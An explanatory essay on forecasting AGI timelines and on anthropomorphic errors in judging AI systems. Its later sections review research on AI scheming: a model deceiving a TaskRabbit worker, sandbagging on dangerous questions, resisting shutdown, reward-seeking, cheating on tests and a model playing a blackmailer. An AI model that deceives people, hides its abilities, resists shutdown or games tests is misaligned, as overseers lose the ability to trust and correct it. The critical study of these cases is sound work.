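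Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 they had tried for 70 years without building AGI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, that they will build it in the next ten years.

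A trial could instead be a doubling of the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. According to Our World in Data, that power has grown about 4.3-fold a year for notable models since 2010, or slightly more than two doublings a year. If growth continues at this rate, it will double about 20 more times in the next decade. Suppose it has doubled 40 times so far.

| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI |
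|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 840 | 120 | 12% |
| A year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A doubling of computing power | 40 | 20 | 33% |

Switching from years to months makes almost no difference, because the next decade is one-seventh as long as the past in either unit. Counting doublings of computing power instead raises the answer from 12% to 33%, because the next decade would then contain half as many trials as the field's whole history. So someone who gives 33% may be no more impressed by recent AI than someone who gives 12%, and may differ only in believing that progress depends on computing power rather than time.

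Another approach is to count the people interested in when AGI will arrive. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that this number has been growing. If it grows exponentially, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so within the last doubling before AGI, so a random asker should expect AGI soon. This argument assumes that you were selected at random from all those people, but no such selection took place.

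### A less optimistic starting point

Applied to AGI research starting in 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argues that anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have started with a much lower probability, and that the rule's high starting probability also inflates its forecasts today.

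Davidson keeps Laplace's method but makes its assumptions explicit. The user has to choose when the trials began, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. With the setting that Davidson prefers for the last of these, and a first-trial chance of 1/*N*, the formula becomes:

P(success in the next m trials) = m/(N+n+m−1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson was writing after 64 failed years and wanted to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, 16 years later. Laplace's rule gives 20%, while Davidson's central estimate of 1/300 for the first year gives 4%.

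The 1/300 comes from reference classes. Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientists set out to achieve, and these took a median of 75 years. He also considers how rarely a technology transforms work and society. If this happens less than once a century, the chance in any one year should be below 1/100. He favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, but calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

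The table gives Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. When trials are measured by researchers' work or computing power, each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total so far. In the last column, the count starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
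|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine such forecasts, Davidson gives each version of the rule a starting weight, then adjusts the weights by how well each version predicted the failures so far. If someone in 1956 had given equal weight to Laplace's rule and the 1/300 version, the probability of 70 straight failures would have been 1/71, or 1.4%, under Laplace's rule and 81% under the 1/300 version. By Bayes' rule, the weight on Laplace's rule, which produced the 12%, would now have fallen from half to less than 2%.

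Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other settings he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. The 8% estimate includes a 10% starting weight on AGI being impossible, and he set this and the other weights by intuition.

His most useful finding concerns the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have been failing to build it since the 1950s. If the chance in the first year was 1/300, after 64 years of failure it is 1/364, only 18% lower. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% can't justify that from the failures alone. They must also assume that, when research began, AGI was likely to take hundreds or thousands of years, which may be right but needs a separate argument.

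Anyone who offers a date for AGI has assumed something about when attempts to build it began and how likely they were to succeed, and Davidson at least puts numbers on his assumptions. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, therefore goes too far in calling the method useless because there is no clear "first trial" of building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. But the method deliberately leaves out a lot, including how capable AI has become. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly news of how much work researchers had done and whether they had succeeded. Someone who has also seen evidence ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't should raise Davidson's 8% to 47%.

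### A curve that reaches infinity

Growth curves do use evidence about how capable AI has become. The most widely read forecast based on one is *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date, but they defended it as plausible and published a computer model to support it. The model estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

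One version of the *AI 2027* model uses METR's "time horizon" measure. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end. The model starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Its forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to what they called superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

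With the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. These times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

| Doublings | Months, if each takes 10% less time | Months, if each takes 4.5 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 23 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29 | 45 | 6 working weeks |
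| 20 | 40 | 90 | 131 working years |
| 40 | 44 | 180 | 137 million working years |

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. titotal shows how odd this is with a test by a Reddit user, who lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI that could do only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would be useless, but the simulation still found mid-2026 to be the most likely time for a superhuman coder. (The median moved to 2035, since the simulation also included slower curves.)

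A curve that reaches infinity can still be a good approximation for a while, as titotal acknowledges, and *AI 2027* switches to another method once the horizon is long enough. *AI 2027* supports this particular curve by arguing that people need fewer new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this is true of people, and even more so of AI systems, which rely on examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects. *AI 2027* also argues that a superhuman AI would have an infinite time horizon. If so, the horizon must reach infinity at some point, but we still wouldn't know when, or whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before or 2% less.

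They also argued that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished AI model, and that accounting for this would make growth look more superexponential. This argument supports the opposite conclusion, because shrinking delays make progress look faster than it was when judged by release dates. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasting model's authors, agreed to remove the argument.

### Changing one assumption at a time

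Readers can find out which assumptions a forecast depends on by changing each one while holding the others fixed. The table does this for the superexponential curve. The baseline threshold for a superhuman coder is a horizon of ten working years of 2,000 hours each, which was Lifland's choice. The figures leave out the model's adjustment for AI speeding up research, which would shorten all of them.

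| Change | Months to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Starting horizon of 1 minute, not 15 | 40 |
| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds | 45 |
| Threshold of 1.5 months, not 10 years | 29 |
| First doubling takes 9 months, not 4.5 | 74 |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time, not 10% | 51 |
| Each doubling takes the same time | 73 |

On this curve, the forecast depends mostly on how long the first doubling takes and how much shorter each later one is. How capable AI is now and how capable it must become make little difference. *AI 2027* gave the first doubling an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, but in the version titotal criticised, it made each later doubling exactly 10% shorter in every superexponential run.

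The starting horizon matters much more if doublings take a constant time. In that case, reducing it to 15 nanoseconds delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years, from 73 months to 234. So the choice of curve also determines which other facts are worth investigating.

Lifland had already revised the model when titotal's critique appeared, and the new version allowed for uncertainty about the shrinkage. titotal thought it met some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let people see where the dates came from and criticise them. That is a good reason to publish the model, but the dates may still be unreliable, because the least bad model available can be a poor one.

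Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal's critique, praises the critique but defends using such models. Its author had rerun the simulation with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the curve had looked suspicious. Anyone who doubts an assumption can test it this way when the code is public. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecasting model should match past data, and its author thinks titotal sometimes demands too much.

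A single assumption can still have a very large effect on AI Futures Project's later forecasting model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, set the doubling time to one month and left everything else at its default. This moved the forecast for an AI that could automate all AI research to January 2027. The post also extended an estimated horizon of 87 hours through seven monthly doublings, reaching more than five working years by the end of 2026, though it warned that the doubling time was unlikely to stay constant. One unusually good model is little evidence for a new growth rate, and a commenter on the post noted that Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, fell back to the older, slower trend.

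More measurements of the same kind may not settle this. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that the best systems were close to exhausting METR's task set, so it was becoming hard to tell a very long horizon from an even longer one.

### What the curve measures

People who agree that AI is improving may still disagree about whether the improvement is speeding up. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that settling this requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and that nobody has one for AI. Suppose a system's time horizon goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight. Each gain is twice the last if measured in hours, but all the gains are equal if measured in doublings. Neither measure shows whether going from four hours to eight is a bigger improvement in ability than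 going from one to two.

Pretraining loss, which companies use internally, measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to do tasks, so lower is better. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do haven't sped up to match, so a plot of loss shows a sharp acceleration that is missing from a plot of test scores.

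The two measures have also diverged the other way. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a comparison of several models that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. That 22-point rise is more than a year and a half of progress at the usual rate for Anthropic's best models. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't show up in the loss.

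### Estimates that look like data

A growth curve may also rest on estimates rather than measurements. Forecasters often plot progress against the computing power used in training, but companies usually keep that figure secret. Our World in Data notes that the figure is missing for about half of notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, and that some of the available figures are estimates.

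Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute, which had typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the best in the world.

Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, explained what had gone wrong in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. That guess depended on others, including how efficiently Anthropic ran its chips, how much profit it made on each answer, and how much text it used for a model of a given size. After the announcement, he revised several of these together and halved his estimate of the hardware involved. He also pointed out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models having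 used more than 10^26 operations.

An error of this size hardly affects a forecast that counts doublings. If outsiders overestimated the computing power by a factor of four, they counted two doublings too many. With 38 past doublings instead of 40, Laplace's rule gives 34% instead of 33%.

A wrong estimate of computing power matters more for explaining why AI improved. Suppose a company's new model improves on its last one by as much as 16 times the computing power would have achieved with the old methods. If outsiders think the company used 8 times as much, they will credit better methods with only a factor of 2. If it actually used twice as much, better methods contributed a factor of 8. Anyone who expects progress to slow when chips and electricity run short is assuming something like the first split, where most of the gain came from computing power, and Anthropic's disclosure weakens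 that prediction.

Progress can still need a lot of computing power, because researchers also use it to test new methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies this to METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Quadrupling both makes research four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone only about doubles its speed. After accounting for the growth in Anthropic's computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A model that predicts rapid self-improvement from labour alone will therefore overestimate its speed unless computing power keeps up.

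### What happened to earlier forecasts

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the field began. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 such predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to excite people, though the forecaster may have retired by the time anyone can check.

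In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for human-level AI. Katja Grace later traced this finding to a mistake in interpreting their spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People still repeat the original claim as a reason to ignore experts.

The long list of failed dates shows that confident predictions of AGI deserve little trust on their own, but it can't show that AGI is far away now. Until someone builds AGI, every prediction whose date has passed will have failed, however close researchers are. The failures also aren't independent, because many of the forecasters read each other and made the same mistakes.

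Numerical forecasts are easier to learn from. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, which the institute reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Here is the average probability each group gave to the AI results that later occurred. The first three results are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

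| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results all have roughly the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. It is therefore safer to treat them as a single piece of evidence that favours the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but we could do that only if the results were independent.

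This shouldn't change our trust in superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises much, because they disagreed with him mainly about whether people would let the damage grow, and test scores are weak evidence about that. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had no meaningful link to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

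### Forecasts that ran too fast

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts predicted 600,000. The actual amount was 10,000 tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the true figure.

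Self-driving cars also arrived later than predicted. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. Both men had products to promote, which may explain some of their optimism.

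In these examples, people underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how quickly companies would deploy machines at scale in the physical world. A developer can try a maths test thousands of times a day, and a wrong answer does no harm. A self-driving car has to handle rare situations on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone, and a carbon-capture company has to build plants. The pattern fits the argument that adoption is slower than invention, but these are only a handful of cases, and people remember the most embarrassing misses best. It also gives little reason to expect slow change in work that AI can do entirely on computers, including much of AI research.

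### Assuming no change, or more of the same

Individual forecasters in the tournament did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose there are 20 possible disasters, each with an independent 5% chance of happening. A well-informed forecaster gives each one 5%, while following the rule amounts to giving each one 0%. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster. That score wouldn't show that disasters are impossible. Similarly, anyone who predicts that AI won't cause a catastrophe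 because catastrophes never happen will look accurate until one happens.

Assuming no change would have missed all four AI results in the table, because the test scores rose and an AI system reached gold level at the Olympiad, which none had done when the tournament began. No change is a poor default in a field where investment and ability are both growing quickly.

Extending a trend is usually better, but the tournament tested this over only about three years, and small errors in a growth rate compound over longer periods. If one forecaster expects training compute to grow 4.3-fold a year and another expects threefold, their forecasts differ by a factor of about 3 after three years and 37 after ten. Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend, and trends in loss, time horizon and test scores can lead to different predictions.

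More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The Institute has also assembled a panel of 339 experts that it surveys roughly every month, so it should be able to compare forecasts with outcomes more often. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If it happens, the result will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, but if it doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

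## Checking words and comparisons for errors about machine minds

A forecast can rest on good data and still go wrong because of a single word. If someone writes that a model "knows" it is in a test or "wants" to stay switched on, the word describes what the model did but also suggests why. Readers may accept that explanation without noticing that nobody has argued for it. Comparisons with people and animals can introduce assumptions in the same way. Critics of AI have described these errors since the 1970s, and psychologists and economists have recently measured some of them.

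### Names, first steps and human motives

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to create. He called names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. He suggested that a researcher rename the UNDERSTAND loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed it understood something.

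Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives later examples. The lead researcher on AlphaGo said that the program "thought" it would win only towards the end of a match. This does little harm, because AlphaGo calculates its chance of winning and anyone can replace "thought" with that number. An IBM executive's remark that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds is more misleading, because there is no such number to replace "read". According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), which summarises a talk by Mitchell, people naturally say that a program that extracts information from texts is reading them, and then assume that it does something very like human reading.

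The names of tests can mislead too. A model can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, and newspapers then report that computers read better than humans. Researchers sometimes correct such names. For example, Hägele and colleagues changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence".

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned about what he called the first-step fallacy, the belief that any improvement in AI, however small, is progress along a single path to human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A monkey can't reach the moon by climbing taller trees, so it is useful to ask whether more of the same AI method could ever reach the goal.

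Yudkowsky has long warned against reading human motives into machines. One of his examples is the old science-fiction magazine cover showing a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why an insect would find her attractive, and treated attractiveness as a property of the woman. The same mistake can support either an alarming or a reassuring prediction. "It will resent having to work for us" depends on the AI having human pride, while a human conscience is needed for "anything that intelligent will see that cruelty is wrong." The usual argument that AI will seek power avoids this error because it rests on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, including goals no human has.

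### Mitchell's four fallacies in late 2026

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wanted to explain why people in AI keep making overconfident predictions. She blames four assumptions:

- Progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence.
- What people find easy is easy for machines, and what people find hard is hard for machines.
- Words such as "learn" and "understand" mean much the same for machines as for people.
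- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine can have it without a body.

She made few dated predictions herself, but a reader in 2021 could reasonably have drawn several from this list.

The warning about narrow tasks was right about Deep Blue, the chess computer that people called the first step of an AI revolution. Its methods turned out to be of little use for building general systems. Mitchell's examples also include GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, but the people who called it a step towards general intelligence were right. Developers extended the same basic method, and a single model can now write software, translate, hold a conversation and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. One difference between the two systems was already visible in 2021, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3 could attempt many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do.

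The warning about easy and hard tasks has held up well, since AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in housework. But it didn't identify which tasks that are easy for people would stay hard for machines. Mitchell put carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and less than two years later millions of people were talking to ChatGPT. She also criticised the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. She thought this vastly underestimated unconscious thought. For tasks that involve text, speech or pictures, Ng's rule has proved more accurate than her criticism.

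Her warning about words still applies, because a vague word doesn't become precise when models improve. Her claim that machines don't learn in the human sense has held up less well. She argued that they often can't use what they have learned in a new context, but current models often can, even when nobody wants them to. For example, when Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on software tests, its behaviour also changed in situations unrelated to the training.

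The claim about bodies has held up worst. Mitchell quotes Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and mockingly adds, "No body needed!" But systems without bodies now do many of the tasks that people do at a computer. A body may still matter for physical work. Human thought may also be closely tied to emotion and the senses, as she argues, but this may not be true of every intelligent system.

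Mitchell also used this claim against predictions of catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of people. She objected that such a system would have to be superintelligent but lack basic common sense. Present models have a good deal of common sense, and any leading model could explain why nobody wants that solution. But a system can know what people want without acting on it, as the reward-seeking experiment with o3 showed.

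Finally, Mitchell thought that AI would probably keep going through "springs" and "winters", with funding rising when people are excited and falling when they are disappointed. No winter has come in the five years since.

### Expecting AI to choose as people do

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people expect an AI system's choices to resemble human ones. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States and gave them nine decisions with real money at stake, such as how much to bet on a gamble and how much to share with a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen, on average, when asked to make the same decisions for a human user. They earned an extra ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants didn't know that.

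| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

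In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. He and colleagues score each prediction by how far it lies from the human average towards the AI's, from 0 (at the human average) to 1 (at the AI's). For the gift to a stranger, people gave 27.3 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would give 31.7, but it gave 48.9. The prediction covered 4.4 of the 21.7 tokens between the two averages, a score of 0.20, which was the highest of the nine. The lowest was 0.08.

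People also expected the AI to choose as they would. When one participant gave the stranger 10 tokens more than another did, they predicted, on average, that the AI would give 3.5 tokens more. This difference ranged from 1.5 to 4.9 tokens across the nine decisions. Participants who had been generous in similar problems also expected the AI to be generous in a tenth problem that they had never faced themselves, so they weren't simply repeating answers they remembered.

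This second effect also occurs when people predict other people. When 300 new participants predicted other people's choices, they projected their own about as strongly as others had with machines. But their average predictions were much more accurate, because human choices are a better guide to what other people will choose than to what a machine will.

He and colleagues also show mathematically how such errors can turn an improvement in AI into a loss. In an example with invented numbers, a person who decides without help loses 1 unit on average, and a person who hands the decision to an AI loses the square of the AI's error. The person notices only half of that error. If the error is 2.1, they expect to lose 1.05², or about 1.1, by handing over the decision, so they decide for themselves and lose 1. A better AI has an error of 1.9. Now they expect to lose only 0.95², or about 0.9, so they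 hand over the decision and lose 1.9², or about 3.6. A prediction that people will be safer as AI becomes better aligned therefore also depends on the assumption that they can judge how well aligned it is.

These effect sizes are for GPT-4o, an older model, and people's predictions were closer to the choices of some smaller models. But anyone who predicts a superintelligent system's behaviour by imagining what they would do in its place is using the method these participants seem to have used, and can't check afterwards whether the prediction was right.

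### Expecting hard things to be hard for AI

People also judge what AI can do by how hard a task is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Yet participants expected it to do worse on the problems that people find harder. As difficulty rose, their predictions for the AI fell about half as steeply as their predictions for a human. They also lost more confidence in the AI when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

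The same thing happened outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents answers that were equally useless but differed in how sensible the mistake looked. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, an answer about where to install the seat is a more human mistake than one about baby food. Of the parents who saw sensible-looking mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. The chatbot was very accurate overall, so parents inferred too much from a strange mistake.

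Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one AI answer to another. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. People who saw the model Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

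Vafa and colleagues used these data to estimate how well eight models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. GPT-4 came first if people used a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right. If people used a model only when they were 99% sure it would be right, GPT-4 came last, because its good answers had made them too confident about other questions. The scores at that level were close, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392 across the eight models.

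Forecasters can underestimate or overestimate an AI system by assuming that its abilities go together as a person's do. One forecaster sees a model miscount the letters in "strawberry" and concludes that AI is nowhere near doing research. Another sees a model win a mathematics medal and concludes that it could run a company. Both conclusions would be reasonable about a person, because people who can do hard things can usually do easier ones as well, but for an AI system someone has to test the specific ability.

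### Does experience help?

He and colleagues found that people who used AI at least two days a week were no better than others at predicting its choices, and neither were people who paid for it. Neither group projected their own choices onto the AI significantly less. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI, so the frequent users may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit of using it.

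Direct feedback helped somewhat. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how many another person or an AI system had got right. Without feedback, people expected another person to beat their own score by 0.8 questions and an AI to beat it by 3. Those who saw the true scores after every set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then more slowly. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

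Dreyfuss and Raux found that errors could persist even after longer training. Their participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI, and it would solve 72% of an equal mix. Yet 34% of participants ended up giving every problem to the AI, as if being better at hard problems must make it better at easy ones.

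In that version, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. When the researchers called it a "black box" and removed the human touches, only 15% gave it everything, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that presenting a system as less like a person can help people learn what it does.

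### Do human-sounding words change people's minds?

Even if a name and a typing effect matter, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that human-sounding words in articles about AI also matter. The team gave people seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend videos and products. One version used human terms, saying, for example, that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The other covered the same facts but wrote of the "mechanisms behind them". Another group read an openly alarming text about the dangers of AI. The team analysed answers from 815 people, who gave their views on AI before and after reading.

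The results are Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios like those Ruth and Omar used. When the team combined the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures supported the view that human-sounding words make no difference, and the other was inconclusive. But after reading just one text, the alarming one, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change) and had less faith in safety testing.

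This is good evidence that a few human-sounding words in one article won't greatly change what people think of AI, but years of such words might. Even if it doesn't sway the public, a word like "wants" can hide a missing premise in an argument.

### Lessons from the ape-language studies

Researchers can make these mistakes about their own experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of scheming in AI repeat the errors of scientists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They don't claim scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

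The most famous of the apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But she might have been naming the water and then the bird, and nobody had counted how often her signs made no sense together. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee could use language, recorded everything the animal signed. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. The chimpanzee's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". A simpler explanation than language was that he kept signing until someone gave him the orange.

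Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the work on scheming.

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models can hide their abilities from testers, but the models may simply have been following instructions.

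The third complaint is that nobody has said clearly what would count as scheming. Suppose researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way, though that would sound less sinister.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues think researchers use mental words too freely. One paper reported that models often "know" when they are being evaluated. The models had read transcripts and identified which ones came from tests more accurately than chance. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to claiming that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can recognise photographs of rooms.

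They also suspect motivated reasoning, since a small group of people who already worry about AI wrote most of these papers. That is a good reason to check the studies carefully. Companies that sell AI have the opposite motive, so their reassurances deserve the same scrutiny.

### How researchers have replied

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique, accepted much of it, and in reply distinguished three purposes an experiment can have. If researchers want to know how likely a model is to misbehave, they need good controls, because anyone can get a model to misbehave by telling it to. If they want to know whether a model can do something complicated, one clear demonstration may be enough. If they are looking for exceptions to a claim such as "this model always follows its rules", a single one refutes it.

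This answer is good as long as people conclude only what it supports. Summerfield and colleagues agree that ability alone creates some risk. They consider that risk less serious because people can tell an obedient model what to do, but this is little reassurance if a criminal gives the instructions.

The sharpest disagreement is about mental words such as "belief" and "desire". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. The researcher replied that this comparison supports using mental words, because the character has beliefs and desires even if the actor doesn't share them, and users mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant. Another researcher pointed out that deception means trying to make someone believe what you don't believe yourself, so nobody can define it without mental words.

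Comparing a model to an actor is also less reassuring when the model can use real tools. Playing a blackmailer on stage harms nobody, but a model playing that role with access to a company's email can actually send the threat.

Some later evidence avoids the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe. The reward-seeking experiment had a proper comparison. In the July 2026 incident, nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into cheating, although the incident is only a single case.

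### Morgan's canon and the opposite mistake

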